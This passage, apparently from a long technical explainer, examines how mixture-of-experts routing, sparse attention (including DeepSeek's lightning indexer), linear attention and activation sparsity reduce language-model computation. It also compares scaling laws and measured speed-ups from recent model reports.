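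Suppose a layer has four experts, k is 2, and a token's scores for experts A to D are 0.9, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.1. The router picks A and B, so the layer doesn't run C or D for this token. The scores for A and B add up to 1.6, so A's output gets a weight of 56% and B's gets 44%.

Routers trained with these rules alone tend to overuse a few experts. An expert that receives more tokens gets more training, so its outputs improve and the router picks it more often. Wael (2026), in *Dense vs Sparse Pretraining at Tiny Scale*, trained a small model with four experts in each layer and one expert per token. After 100 training steps, most layers sent nearly all tokens to a single expert. Adding a penalty for uneven use to the training loss prevented this, and the busiest expert then received at most 45% of the tokens.

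A newer method adjusts the scores instead of the loss. Sarkar, Tang and Zha (2026), in *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal*, describe a version in which the training software keeps a correction for each expert. After every step it raises the corrections of underused experts relative to those of overused ones. The router adds the corrections when it picks experts but leaves them out of the weighted sum. In the example, a negative correction for B would send the token to C:

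| Expert | Score | Correction | Score for choosing | Share of output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 | 60% |
| B | 0.7 | −0.2 | 0.5 | – |
| C | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 | 40% |
| D | 0.1 | +0.1 | 0.2 | – |

Balance also matters for speed, because large models spread their experts over many chips, and the less busy chips have to wait for the busiest one.

### Dense pieces for dense chips

Kimi K3, a model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in 2026, uses this kind of correction. According to *GC-MoE K3* (2026), each of its expert layers has 896 routed experts, from which the router picks 16 for each token, and two shared experts that process every token. Each routed expert has three matrices with 33 million weights in total.

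Finding the right weights takes little computation at this scale. The router does 6.4 million multiplications per token, about 1% of the 661 million in the experts that then run, whereas the search in a gated layer with sparse neurons takes a third of the dense computation. The index is also small, since 16 expert numbers at 10 bits each, or 160 bits in total, are enough to locate 528 million weights.

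The chip then gathers all the tokens assigned to a particular expert and multiplies them by that expert's matrices in one batch. These matrices are dense, so ordinary matrix units can handle them without support for sparsity. The units run at close to full speed if the expert has enough tokens.

Noam Shazeer and colleagues at Google made the idea work at scale in 2017, before the transformer, with models of up to 137 billion weights. In 2021 a Google team that included Shazeer presented the Switch Transformer, which simplified routing by sending each token to just one expert. They reported that it could pretrain up to 7 times as fast as a dense model with the same computing resources. This speedup was measured in elapsed time on actual chips, but the dense model was of modest size.

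### Total and active weights

Most leading open models now use experts. The table gives their total and active parameters. The figures for the two Kimi models come from Moonshot AI's own documents, *Kimi K2* (2025) and the *Kimi K3* model card. The figures for the smaller models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and OpenAI come from *Pruning and Distilling Mixture-of-Experts into Dense Language Models* (2026).

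| Model | Developer | Total | Active | Active share | Total ÷ active |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | Moonshot AI (China) | 1 trillion | 32 billion | 3.2% | 31 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI (China) | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 3.7% | 27 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Alibaba (China) | 30.5 billion | 3.3 billion | 10.8% | 9.2 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | DeepSeek (China) | 15.7 billion | 2.4 billion | 15.3% | 6.5 |
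| gpt-oss-20b | OpenAI (United States) | 20.9 billion | 3.6 billion | 17.2% | 5.8 |

The Kimi K3 row also gives the size of the newer Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes as K3 with further training. Larger models tend to be sparser. DeepSeek's much larger V3, from December 2024, uses 37 billion of its 671 billion weights per token, or 5.5%.

The share of weights active for each token is higher than the share of routed experts in use, because some parts of the model process every token. Kimi K3 uses 1.8% of its routed experts for each token but 3.7% of its weights. Its 92 expert layers hold about 2.72 trillion weights in routed experts, of which 49 billion are active for each token. The other 55 billion active weights belong to the shared experts, the attention step and the rest of the model.

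Developers also count active weights differently. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) describes a model with 31.7 billion weights. Of these, 3.75 billion are active if the count includes the table that turns input tokens into activations, and 3.31 billion by Nvidia's convention, which leaves that table out.

The last column compares each model with a dense model that has the same total number of weights. That dense model would usually be better, so the ratio is not an efficiency gain. DeepSeekMoE, an early model with 16 billion weights and 2.8 billion active, performs about as well as a dense model with 7 billion. Its ratio is 5.7, but it reduces computation at equal quality by a factor of only about 2.5.

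### Efficiency leverage

Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Greater Leverage*, measured that saving directly. Their efficiency leverage is the computation needed to train a dense model to a given loss, divided by the computation a mixture of experts needs to reach the same loss. The team, at the Chinese company Ant Group, trained more than 300 models with up to 28 billion weights and found that three quantities largely determine the leverage:

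- the activation ratio A, the share of all experts, including shared ones, that process a token
- the granularity G, twice the width of the model divided by the width of an expert, so a higher G means smaller experts
- the training budget C, in operations

With their fitted constants, the law is approximately

leverage = (A + 0.0163)^(−p)

p = 0.0761 × log₁₀ C − 1.23 + 0.117 × log₂ G − 0.0167 × (log₂ G)²

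A larger p means more leverage. It rises with the budget and is highest at a granularity of about 11 or 12. Very large experts give the router too few combinations to choose from, while very small ones are harder to use evenly. At a budget of 10²² operations and a granularity of 12, the law gives these values:

| Activation ratio | Stored experts per active one | Predicted leverage |
|---|---|---|
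| 25% | 4 | 2.4 |
| 12.5% | 8 | 3.6 |
| 6.3% | 16 | 5.2 |
| 3.1% | 32 | 7.2 |
| 1.6% | 64 | 9.4 |
| 0.8% | 128 | 11.2 |

Extra experts always help, but by less and less. Going from 32 stored experts per active one to 64 raises the leverage by 30%, and doubling again raises it by another 20%. The constant 0.0163 limits the leverage to about 14.5 at this budget, however many experts the model has. This limit rises with the budget, as does the leverage at a fixed activation ratio. At a ratio of 3.1%, the law gives a leverage of 4.5 at 10²⁰ operations and 7.2 at 10²².

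Tian and colleagues fitted the law on budgets of up to 3 × 10²⁰ operations. They then tested it at a much larger scale by training a mixture of experts called Ling-mini-beta and a dense model on the same trillion tokens.

| | Ling-mini-beta | Dense model |
|---|---|---|
| Total weights | 17.5 billion | 6.1 billion |
| Active weights | 0.85 billion | 6.1 billion |
| Average test score | 45.5 | 44.0 |

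The two models' training losses ended within about 0.01 of each other. Both were trained on the same text, so the saving in computation is roughly the ratio of their active weights, or 7.2. That is far below Ling-mini-beta's ratio of total to active weights, which is 21. The result is good evidence for the law because the team made the prediction first.

Although the averages are similar, some individual scores differ widely. Ling-mini-beta scored 51.8 on a stricter version of a programming test, while the dense model scored 35.4. On BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning problems, the dense model led by 48.0 to 35.7. Some of this may be noise, as the programming gap was under 4 points on the original version of the test.

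### Why the scaling laws disagree

Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2025) reached a different conclusion about how sparse a model should be. In *Towards a Comprehensive Scaling Law of Mixture-of-Experts*, they ran 446 experiments at Tencent and found that loss is lowest when each token uses 20 to 43% of the weights. The best share falls as models grow, from about 40% at 30 billion weights to 22% at 671 billion. All the large models in the figures above use a far smaller share.

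The disagreement comes mostly from what each team kept constant. Tian and colleagues fixed the computation per token and added experts. They did not penalize storing more weights, so the sparsest model wins. Zhao and colleagues fixed the total number of weights and changed how many each token used, without penalizing the extra computation, which favours a much denser model.

Suppose a model has 100 billion weights and uses 5 billion of them for each token. Increasing the total to 400 billion while still using 5 billion would improve the model according to Tian's measure. Keeping the total at 100 billion but using 20 billion would improve it according to Zhao's, but each token would need four times the computation. Both changes could lower the loss, so the two results don't contradict each other.

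Zhao and colleagues found a limit to how many weights a token should use, even when computation isn't a constraint. They raised the share of weights each token used by making experts larger and reducing their number. If seven experts make up 43% of a model, the router has only about 16 to choose from and can no longer match experts closely to tokens.

Once they took cost into account, Zhao and colleagues recommended an active share of 5 to 9%, which is much closer to current practice. They raised the active share one percentage point at a time until the improvement in loss fell below a threshold, so the range depends on the threshold they chose. Their experiments used models with at most 9 billion weights, so the recommendations for models with hundreds of billions are extrapolations.

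In 2022, Aidan Clark and colleagues concluded that the advantage of experts over dense models shrinks as models grow, whereas Tian and colleagues found that it increases with training compute. Tian's team points out that Clark's models all trained on the same amount of text. For a given amount of training compute, a mixture of experts does best with less computation per token and more tokens than a dense model. At 10²² operations, by the team's formulas, it should train on about 1.8 times as much text, so fixing the amount of text puts it at a disadvantage.

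The best design may also change with scale in ways these laws leave out. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Expert-Attention Allocation in Mixture-of-Experts*, found that as the compute budget grows, a larger share of it should go to experts rather than attention, but that this share grows more slowly in very sparse models. Tian and colleagues found that the split makes little difference as long as attention takes 20 to 50% of the operations.

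Theory is little help in choosing the number of experts. Zoubeirou a Mayaki (2026), in *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers*, proves worst-case limits on the error of such models. The limits fall as active weights increase, at the same rate as for dense networks, but routing adds a term to the error. The large gains that Tian and colleagues measured must come from something a worst-case analysis leaves out, such as experts that specialise in different kinds of text.

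### Storing and reaching the experts

Efficiency leverage counts only operations. Most obviously, it leaves out the memory that the idle experts take up. At 4 bits each, the 2.8 trillion weights of Kimi K3 take up 1.4 terabytes. A B200 has about 179 gigabytes of usable memory, so the weights alone fill almost all of eight chips and leave little room for the key-value cache. At 16 bits, they need 32 chips. A dense model with 104 billion weights, as many as Kimi K3 uses for a token, would need 52 gigabytes at 4 bits and fit on one chip.

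Each token's activations then have to move between chips. With 32 chips, each holds 28 of the 896 experts in every layer, and a token's 16 experts may be on 16 different chips. The layer has to send the activations to all of them and collect the outputs before the next layer can start. Kimi K3 reduces this traffic by compressing each token from 7,168 numbers to 3,584 before the routed experts process it. Even so, at 16 bits per number, sending 16 copies out and 16 results back transfers 229 kilobytes per layer for each token, or about 21 megabytes over the whole model.

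Links between servers are slower than links within a server, and their delays vary more. Sarkar and colleagues, at Amazon, found that spreading experts over more chips made training faster up to eight chips, the number in one server, and slower beyond that. They recorded occasional delays between servers of 100 to 1,000 times the typical length, and a single late message can delay every chip in the group.

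Small experts also leave matrix units underused. If a chip processes 8,192 tokens at a time and each token uses 2 of 96 experts, each expert gets only about 171 tokens on average. A dense layer would multiply all 8,192 by the same matrix. Sarkar and colleagues found that treating the experts' work as one large multiplication can overestimate a chip's efficiency by up to a factor of ten.

A company that serves many users faces the batch effect described earlier. If tokens pick experts independently, a batch of 64 needs 68% of Kimi K3's routed experts and a batch of 256 needs 99%. With 16-bit weights, an A100's speed is limited by memory bandwidth until each expert receives about 153 tokens, after which it is limited by arithmetic. Reaching that point would take a batch of about 8,600 tokens. Experts therefore suit a service with enough users to fill such batches and, to some extent, a single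 user with enough memory, who reads only the active weights.

### The best sparsity on a real cluster

Sarkar and colleagues included these overheads in a scaling law. They first trained about 150 models, with up to 79 billion total weights each, and fitted a formula for the loss. When they counted only operations, they found, like Tian and colleagues, that the loss kept falling as sparsity increased, up to the sparsest models in their data, at 98.5% sparsity, or 1.5% of weights active.

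They then asked which model would reach the lowest loss on a given number of chips in a given number of days. This depends on utilisation, the share of a chip's peak speed that goes into useful operations:

useful operations = number of chips × peak speed × time × utilisation

Utilisation falls as models become sparser. On 512 chips, the sparsest models in one comparison took 1.7 times as long per useful operation as the least sparse. In another, models with the smallest experts took 2.66 times as long as those with the largest. If slowdowns of this size applied to Ling-mini-beta relative to its dense counterpart, its 7.2-fold saving in operations would shrink to a 2.7- to 4.2-fold saving in chip time. This is only a rough guide, because Sarkar and colleagues compared mixtures of experts with each other rather than with dense models.

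For 256 B200 chips and 20 days, the best design had these properties:

| Property | Value |
|---|---|
| Experts per layer | 96, with 2 picked for each token |
| Active weights | 14.5 billion |
| Total weights | about 330 billion |
| Sparsity | 95.6% |
| Training text | 1.42 trillion tokens |
| Utilisation | 12.4% |

Another design kept the chips busier and completed 58% more useful operations in the same 20 days, but its predicted loss was higher because it had fewer, larger experts. The best design therefore balances how much each operation lowers the loss against how many operations the chips can complete.

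Across clusters of 128 to 1,024 chips and periods of 10 to 40 days, the best sparsity stayed between 91.5% and 96.3%, meaning that 3.7 to 8.5% of the weights are active. This range largely overlaps with the 5 to 9% that Zhao and colleagues recommended using a different method. Kimi K3 is at the sparse end of Sarkar's range, and Kimi K2 is slightly beyond it.

The upper end of the range may be too low, because real sparse models may lose less speed than the calculation assumes. Sarkar and colleagues trained four of the designs to check their predictions. They expected the sparsest, with 250 billion weights, to reach 60% of the utilisation of the fastest design, but it reached 84%. The range applies only to training on one type of server with one set of software.

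The real runs did confirm that ranking designs by operation count can give the wrong order. For most of the training, a design with 126 billion weights and very small experts had a lower loss than the 250-billion-weight design after the same number of operations. But the smaller model had lower utilisation, so the larger one moved ahead much earlier when measured by chip time. The larger model was also slightly sparser, so this is mainly evidence that small experts, rather than sparsity, reduce utilisation.

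### Less computation but more storage

Pruning can reduce both the computation and the storage a model needs, while a mixture of experts reduces computation by increasing storage. At about equal quality, Ling-mini-beta needs 7.2 times fewer operations per token than the dense model but stores 2.9 times as many weights.

Comparing models of equal total size makes the trade-off clearer. Wael trained three small models on the same simple children's stories, keeping everything except their sizes and layer types as similar as possible. Lower loss is better.

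| Model | Total weights | Active weights | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small dense | 14.9 million | 14.9 million | 1.655 |
| Mixture of experts | 21.1 million | 14.8 million | 1.579 |
| Large dense | 21.1 million | 21.1 million | 1.561 |

The mixture of experts achieved about 81% of the larger dense model's improvement over the small dense model, with slightly fewer active weights than the small model. It was slightly worse than the larger model, which used the same storage. These models are tiny, and the mixture is only 30% sparse, so the exact share is weak evidence about a model like Kimi K3.

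A mixture of experts can outperform a dense model of the same total size when both use the same amount of training computation. Wael cites larger experiments from 2026 in which well-tuned mixtures did so. One likely reason is that a mixture uses less computation per token, so it can train on more text with the same total computation.

That advantage depends on having enough new text. *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026) reports that mixtures of experts overfit more than dense models when they train on the same text repeatedly. *When Data Is Scarce* finds that networks with sparse weights overfit less than dense ones. The difference makes sense if overfitting depends on how much a model can store, because pruning leaves fewer weights for memorising the text and adding experts provides more.

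Using a few experts for each token therefore supports only part of the 2021 claim. Hoefler and colleagues expected up to 100 times less computation and up to 100 times less storage, but this form of sparsity increases storage. Its sevenfold saving in operations is larger than the 2.6 times that Frantar and colleagues measured for pruned language models at equal quality, and existing chips can achieve a much larger share of it. By Tian's law, however, even a model with unlimited experts would need more than 10²⁸ training operations to reach a hundredfold saving, over a million times what Ling-mini-beta used.

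## Attending to part of the context

An expert layer does the same amount of work for every token, but attention does slightly more for each successive token because there is one more earlier token to process. In each layer, the model computes three lists of numbers for a token, called its query, key and value. It multiplies the query by the key of every earlier token to get scores, and softmax converts these scores into shares that weight the earlier tokens' values.

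A text of L tokens therefore needs about L²/2 comparisons per layer. This is half the number of links counted in the first section, because a language model compares each token only with earlier ones. At 131,072 tokens that is 8.6 billion comparisons, and doubling the text quadruples that number.

The key-value cache holds the keys and values of all earlier tokens, so the amount of data read for each new token grows in proportion to the context length L. Patel and Singh calculate that the cache of LLaMA-2-7B grows from 2.1 gigabytes at 4,096 tokens to 68.7 gigabytes at 131,072, about five times the size of the weights. Savings from reading less of the cache persist at large batch sizes, unlike those from skipping neurons or experts.

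### Patterns fixed in advance

Early sparse attention used the same pattern for every text. In a local window, each token attends only to the last few hundred or few thousand tokens. OpenAI's Sparse Transformer (2019) combined a window with a stride, which adds every hundredth token or so from further back. With both set to 128, a token at position 16,384 attends to 128 nearby tokens and 128 distant ones, a 64th of the full number. Later designs added a few global tokens that attend to every token in the text and that every token can attend to.

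A fixed pattern takes no effort to find, but it doesn't adapt to the content of the text. *GLM-5* (2026), the technical report on a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, describes a test on an older model, GLM-9B. The team limited every second layer to a window of 4,096 tokens without retraining the model. On RULER, a set of artificial tests such as finding facts planted in a long text, the score at 128,000 tokens fell from 75.3 to 6.5. It rose to 54.0 when the team instead searched for the layers that least needed full attention and applied the window to those.

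### DeepSeek Sparse Attention

DeepSeek (2025) released a method that chooses the tokens by content in an experimental model, V3.2-Exp, in September 2025. Zhipu AI has since adopted it for GLM-5. As *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes it, each attention layer gains a small extra component called the lightning indexer, and works as follows:

1. For the current token, the indexer computes several short queries, one for each of its heads, and a weight for each head. Every earlier token already has one short indexer key in memory.
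2. The indexer multiplies each query by an earlier token's key, replaces negative results with zero, and adds up the results using the head weights. This gives the earlier token's score.
3. The layer keeps the k tokens with the highest scores.
4. Ordinary attention runs on those k tokens and ignores the rest.

As a formula, the score of an earlier token s for the current token t is

score = Σⱼ wⱼ × ReLU(qⱼ · kₛ)

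where qⱼ and wⱼ are the query and weight of head j, and kₛ is the earlier token's key. Suppose there are two heads, with queries (1, 1) and (1, −1) and weights 1 and 0.5:

| Earlier token | Key | Head 1 | Head 2 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 1) | 3 | 1 | 3.5 |
| B | (−1, 0) | −1, so 0 | −1, so 0 | 0 |
| C | (0, 2) | 2 | −2, so 0 | 2 |
| D | (1, −1) | 0 | 2 | 1 |

If k is 2, the layer attends to A and C.

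DeepSeek started from a finished dense model instead of training from scratch. It froze everything except the new indexers and trained them on 2.1 billion tokens to reproduce how full attention distributed its weights. It then switched on the selection, with k set to 2,048, and trained the whole model on another 944 billion tokens to adapt it. GLM-5 reports that 20 billion tokens were enough for this second stage.

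### The cost at 131,072 tokens

The indexer still scores every pair of tokens, so its work is quadratic, but each score is cheap. If scoring a pair costs a and attending to a pair costs b, then for a long prompt

dense cost ≈ b × L²/2

sparse cost ≈ a × L²/2 + b × L × k

In the larger of the two models in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), scoring an entry takes 64 heads × 128 numbers, or 8,192 multiplications. Attending to it takes 131,072, so a is about b/16. The indexer also uses smaller number formats, which further reduces the compute needed for scoring.

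In a prompt of 131,072 tokens, the last token attends to 2,048 tokens, which cuts the multiplications in the attention step alone 64-fold. The average cut over the whole prompt is 32-fold, because earlier tokens have fewer predecessors to skip. Including the indexer's multiplications reduces the gain to 12.8-fold for the last token and 10.7-fold for the whole prompt. The table gives the figures for the last token at other lengths, with the same k and a = b/16.

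| Position in the text | Cut in the attention step | Gain including the indexer |
|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 1 | 0.9 |
| 8,192 | 4 | 3.2 |
| 32,768 | 16 | 8 |
| 131,072 | 64 | 12.8 |
| 1,048,576 | 512 | 15.5 |

Up to 2,048 tokens the layer selects everything, and the indexer is pure overhead. DeepSeek uses a separate routine for short prompts for this reason. At the other end, the gain levels off at b/a, or 16, since by then nearly all the work is searching. (Rubin's 2:4 compression of attention scores is a much milder kind of sparsity, which keeps half of the scores at any length.)

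With selection, the cache still has to hold every token, because one that is irrelevant to the current token may matter for the next. The cache also grows slightly, because it stores an indexer key for each token. If a token's entry takes 1,152 bytes per layer and its indexer key another 128, storage rises by 11%, while the amount to read for the last token falls from 151 megabytes per layer to 19, about 17 of which are indexer keys.

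### Measured times

The GLM-5 team reports that attention computation fell by a factor of 1.5 to 2 for long sequences, and that the model can handle 128,000 tokens at half the GPU cost. This is well short of the tenfold gain calculated above. The indexer seems to explain much of the difference, because it takes up a larger share of the time than of the multiplications.

Bai, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *IndexCache*, timed a 30-billion-weight model with DeepSeek's method on Nvidia H100 chips, and then removed three quarters of its indexers. The time saved gives an estimate of what all the indexers cost. These are the seconds needed to read a prompt:

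| Prompt length | All indexers | A quarter of the indexers | Estimated time in indexers | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.57 | 0.45 | 0.16 | 0.41 |
| 60,000 | 3.38 | 2.59 | 1.05 | 2.33 |
| 120,000 | 8.57 | 5.66 | 3.9 | 4.7 |
| 200,000 | 19.5 | 10.7 | 11.7 | 7.8 |

The estimates closely fit the formula. As the prompt grows 3.3-fold, from 60,000 to 200,000 tokens, the indexers' time grows 11-fold (the square of 3.3) and the time for everything else grows 3.3-fold. At 200,000 tokens, the model spends about 60% of its time running the indexers to select which tokens to attend to.

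Text generation slows less as the prompt gets longer. For a single user, the model with all its indexers generated 73.5 tokens a second after a 10,000-token prompt and 58 after a 200,000-token one. With a quarter of the indexers, it generated 86 tokens a second after the longer prompt.

Neighbouring layers choose 70 to 100% of the same tokens, so a layer can reuse the previous layer's selection instead of having its own indexer. Bai and colleagues did not time a dense model, so none of these figures is a speed-up over full attention.

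### Tokens that the indexer misses

Most long-context tests show little or no loss. DeepSeek cites an independent test, AA-LCR, in which V3.2-Exp scored four points higher than its dense predecessor. When the GLM-5 team converted a smaller model, GLM-4.7-Flash, its RULER score at 128,000 tokens fell only 0.35 points, from 79.2. The score was 71.4 when only the indexers had been trained and the rest of the model had not yet adapted. So the selection drops useful tokens, and further training makes the model less dependent on them.

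*GLM-5* calls the method "lossless by construction", which is too strong. The cache keeps every token, but a token outside a layer's top k contributes nothing to that layer's output. On 128,000-token versions of two question-answering tests, the sparse GLM-5 base model improved from 79.7 to 86.0 on SQuAD but fell from 66.3 to 63.0 on HotpotQA, where the answer depends on facts from separate passages. Two tests are limited evidence, but one would expect selection to hurt on tasks like HotpotQA. A question that depends on more than 2,048 scattered tokens, such as a count of every mention of a common name, would be even harder. However, other layers and later tokens make their own selections, so the model may still find something that one indexer missed.

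Poor selections by the indexer can hurt long-context performance. When Bai and colleagues kept only every fourth indexer in the 30-billion-weight model, its average score on five long-context tests fell from 50.2 to 43.0. The average was 49.9 when they instead searched for the most important quarter of the indexers and kept those. In both cases, the model's average on general and reasoning tests stayed within a point of the original, so those tests would not have revealed the drop in long-context performance.

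*Multi-layer Indexer* (2026) reports a more extreme case. With only one in 32 of its indexers kept, DeepSeek-V3.2 lost 2.7 points on LongBench, a test of long documents, and 29.8 points on its successor, LongBench v2. Retraining the remaining indexers reduced the loss on LongBench v2 to 5.2 points.

Developers of faster selectors usually report recall, which *AttentionIndex* (2026) defines as the fraction of the full indexer's top k that the faster method also finds. DeepSeek, for example, stored V4's scores in a smaller number format, which doubled the speed of the selection step with a recall of 99.7%. But even a recall of 100% would only mean that the faster method picks the same tokens as the full indexer, which may itself pick the wrong ones.

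### Searching a smaller cache

DeepSeek's V4 models, released in preview in April 2026, shrink the cache before searching it. Nearly all the layers alternate between two kinds of attention. One kind merges the cache entries of every four tokens into one, and its indexer picks 512 merged entries in V4-Flash or 1,024 in V4-Pro. The other merges the entries of every 128 tokens into one and attends to all the merged entries, about 8,000 for a million tokens. Both kinds also attend to the last 128 tokens unmerged.

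The table compares the models with V3.2 at a million tokens, according to *DeepSeek-V4*.

| Model | Active weights | Operations per new token | Size of cache |
|---|---|---|---|
| V3.2 | 37 billion | 100% | 100% |
| V4-Pro | 49 billion | 27% | 10% |
| V4-Flash | 13 billion | 10% | 7% |

V4-Pro is better evidence for the new attention than V4-Flash, which would need fewer operations even without it. But even after merging, a V4-Pro indexer must score 262,144 entries at this length, which takes 16 times as many multiplications as attending to the 1,024 it selects.

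*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a model released in September 2026 that also reduces the searching. Only four of its 40 layers scan the whole context. Four others search a shortlist of at most 16,384 positions selected by an earlier layer, and most of the rest reuse an existing selection. As a result, each new token takes only a quarter more operations with a million tokens of context than with 4,000. This figure is calculated and counts an operation on 4-bit numbers as a quarter of one on 16-bit numbers.

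Only the same four layers create a long-range cache, and three of them merge tokens in pairs, so each token adds only 2.5 entries. These take 890 bytes in total, about a fifth of it for the indexer. A million tokens fit in about 0.9 gigabytes, whereas Llama 3 8B needs 17.2 gigabytes for 128,000. Almost all of that saving comes from merging tokens, sharing entries between layers and storing them in 4 bits, rather than from sparsity. DeepSeek's engineers turned to storage because sparse attention had already cut the computation, which left storing and moving the cache as the more pressing limits.

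It is hard to tell what all this does to accuracy. On LongBench v2, the base versions of V3.2, V4-Flash and V4.1-Flash score 40.2, 44.7 and 45.2, but the models also differ in training data and in many other ways.

### Linear attention

Linear attention avoids the cache. Each layer keeps a table of numbers of fixed size, updates it with every token and reads it instead of the earlier tokens, so the total work grows in proportion to L while memory stays constant. A fixed table cannot hold every detail of a long text, so many developers build hybrids that keep full attention in some layers. The GLM-5 team tested hybrids of GLM-9B, replacing full attention in half of the layers and training each version on 190 billion more tokens. The replacements included Gated DeltaNet, an established form of linear attention, and SimpleGDN, the team's simplified version, which reuses more of the original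 weights.

| Half of the layers use | RULER at 64,000 tokens | RULER at 128,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Full attention, like the rest | 85.4 | 75.3 |
| Windows, in alternate layers | 65.9 | 44.9 |
| Windows, in the best layers found by search | 83.7 | 69.6 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 76.8 | 64.0 |
| SimpleGDN | 81.8 | 67.0 |

All the alternatives lost far more than the 0.35 points that GLM-4.7-Flash lost with DeepSeek's method in every layer. However, the two experiments used different models, and converting a finished model may put linear attention at a disadvantage compared with training a hybrid from the start. Linear attention did better than full attention on a test of learning from examples in the prompt, where SimpleGDN scored 81.8 at 128,000 tokens and full attention scored 77.4. But a hybrid that keeps full attention in half of its layers can at best halve the computation for attention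 on a long text, and its cache still grows with every token. To save more, it has to give up full attention in more layers, and those layers lose the ability to look up exact details.

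## Whether the gains multiply

No single form of sparsity has made a whole language model 100 times as efficient at equal quality, so such a gain would have to come from combining several forms. Their savings multiply only if they reduce the same work. Mixture-of-experts reduces work in the feed-forward layers and sparse attention reduces it in the attention step, so a 16-fold saving in one and an 8-fold saving in the other do not give a 128-fold saving overall.

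### Experts and sparse attention together

When sparsity makes two parts of a model cheaper, Amdahl's law becomes

total gain = 1 / (f₁/g₁ + f₂/g₂ + share left untouched)

Each f is a part's share of the original cost, and each g is the factor by which that part's cost falls. In an invented example, the feed-forward layers take 60% of a dense model's cost and experts cut that by a factor of 16, attention takes 30% and sparse attention cuts it by a factor of 8, and the remaining 10% is unchanged. The feed-forward layers and attention each then cost 3.75% of the original total. With the unchanged 10%, the new total is 17.5% of the original, an overall gain of about 5.7 times.

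The untouched tenth of the original cost now makes up 57% of the remaining cost, and it would limit the total gain to 10 times even if everything else were free. Doubling the saving from experts, from 16 to 32 times, would raise the total gain only to 6.4 times, while making the untouched part twice as fast would raise it to 8 times.

| Feed-forward share (cut 16 times) | Attention share (cut 8 times) | Untouched share | Total gain |
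|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 25% | 3.2 |
| 60% | 30% | 10% | 5.7 |
| 30% | 60% | 10% | 5.2 |
| 66% | 33% | 1% | 10.8 |
| 67% | 33% | 0% | 12 |

The total saving cannot exceed the largest saving in any one part of the model, which is 16-fold here. A 100-fold total would require reducing the work in some part at least 100-fold and leaving almost no work untouched.

In real models, each component's share of the computation depends heavily on the length of the text. *Depth-Recurrent Attention Mixture (Dreamer)* (2026) lists the operations per token in a small mixture-of-experts model. Attention takes 29% of them at 1,024 tokens of context and 93% at 131,072.

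For a large model, *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) gives enough detail for a rough estimate. MiniMax-M2 has 229.9 billion weights, 9.8 billion of them active. It picks 8 of 256 experts for each token and uses full attention in every layer. These figures imply about 7.1 billion active weights in the experts and 2.7 billion elsewhere. Each active weight takes two operations per token. Attention adds about 1.5 million operations for every earlier token, assuming that each attention head works with 128 numbers and using the counting rule in *Trajectory-Level Speculation with Semantic Verification for Tool-Using Agents* (2026).

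The next table compares two hypothetical versions of M2. The first runs 128 experts per token with full attention, and the table's shares are shares of this version's total work. The second runs the usual 8 experts per token and does an eighth of the attention work.

| Tokens of context | Experts | Attention | Everything else | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 95% | 3% | 2% | 11.7 |
| 32,768 | 80% | 18% | 2% | 10.9 |
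| 131,072 | 53% | 46% | 1% | 9.7 |

The untouched share is much smaller than in the illustration, so the total is about twice as high. But the table counts only operations, and the version with 128 experts would probably be the better model. The experts in Ling-mini-beta saved a factor of 7.2 at equal quality. If 7.2 replaced 16, the total could not exceed 8.

### Inactive neurons inside the experts

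Two kinds of sparsity can also apply to the same work. For example, a router may choose only a few experts for a token, and many neurons inside those experts may be inactive. *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models* (2025) reports that experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B have about as much activation sparsity as dense models. *Mixture of Neuron Experts* (2025) finds that most neurons in the chosen experts are nearly inactive, and proposes a model that keeps only the neurons with the highest gate values.

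Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Intra-expert Activation Sparsity for Efficient Mixture-of-Expert Execution*, measured how sparse the activations within each expert could be made in six trained models with 1 to 397 billion weights. They set the smallest activations to zero and looked for the highest sparsity at which a model kept 95% of its average score. This was 26.5% for the smallest model and 89.3% for the largest.

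Those averages hide a large loss on problems that need long answers. With 90% of the neurons in its routed experts switched off, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B scored almost as well as before on multiple-choice science questions, but its score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 90.6% to 76.6%. A few sensitive tokens caused most of the damage. The worst 5% of tokens accounted for 55% of the difference between the sparse model's predictions and the dense model's.

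They then trained a small network to set the cutoff separately for each token and expert, so that sensitive tokens could use more neurons. The GSM8K score recovered to 89.8% with 92.8% of the neurons inactive. However, the training data for this network included the model's own answers to GSM8K's training problems, which may have raised the score. The score on a second reasoning test, BIG-Bench Hard, recovered almost fully in this model but stayed 3.3 points below the original score in a larger one.

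On paper, the two savings multiply to a factor of 84. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B uses 8 of its 256 experts, a 32-fold reduction. Skipping 92.8% of the neurons reduces the work inside each expert by a further factor of only 2.6, because the gate matrix must still be computed in full. The combined figure applies only to the routed experts, and only in comparison with a model that runs every expert.

The measured gain from the second step was much smaller. Park and colleagues built it into vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, and the expert layers ran up to 2.3 times as fast on an Nvidia H200. Those layers took about 45% of the running time, so even if they had taken no time, the whole model would have run only 1.8 times as fast. The headline result was a model that ran 1.37 times as fast, rising to about 1.5 times in the best configurations. With 512 requests at a time the gain almost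 disappeared, and with four at a time an AMD chip ran the sparse version 3 to 10% more slowly than the dense one.

Experts do help in one way, by letting inactive neurons save memory traffic in larger batches. In an ordinary feed-forward layer with 93% of neurons inactive, a batch of 64 tokens needs almost all the skippable weights. With 8 of 256 experts used per token, the same batch gives each expert two tokens on average, which need only about 14% of its skippable weights.

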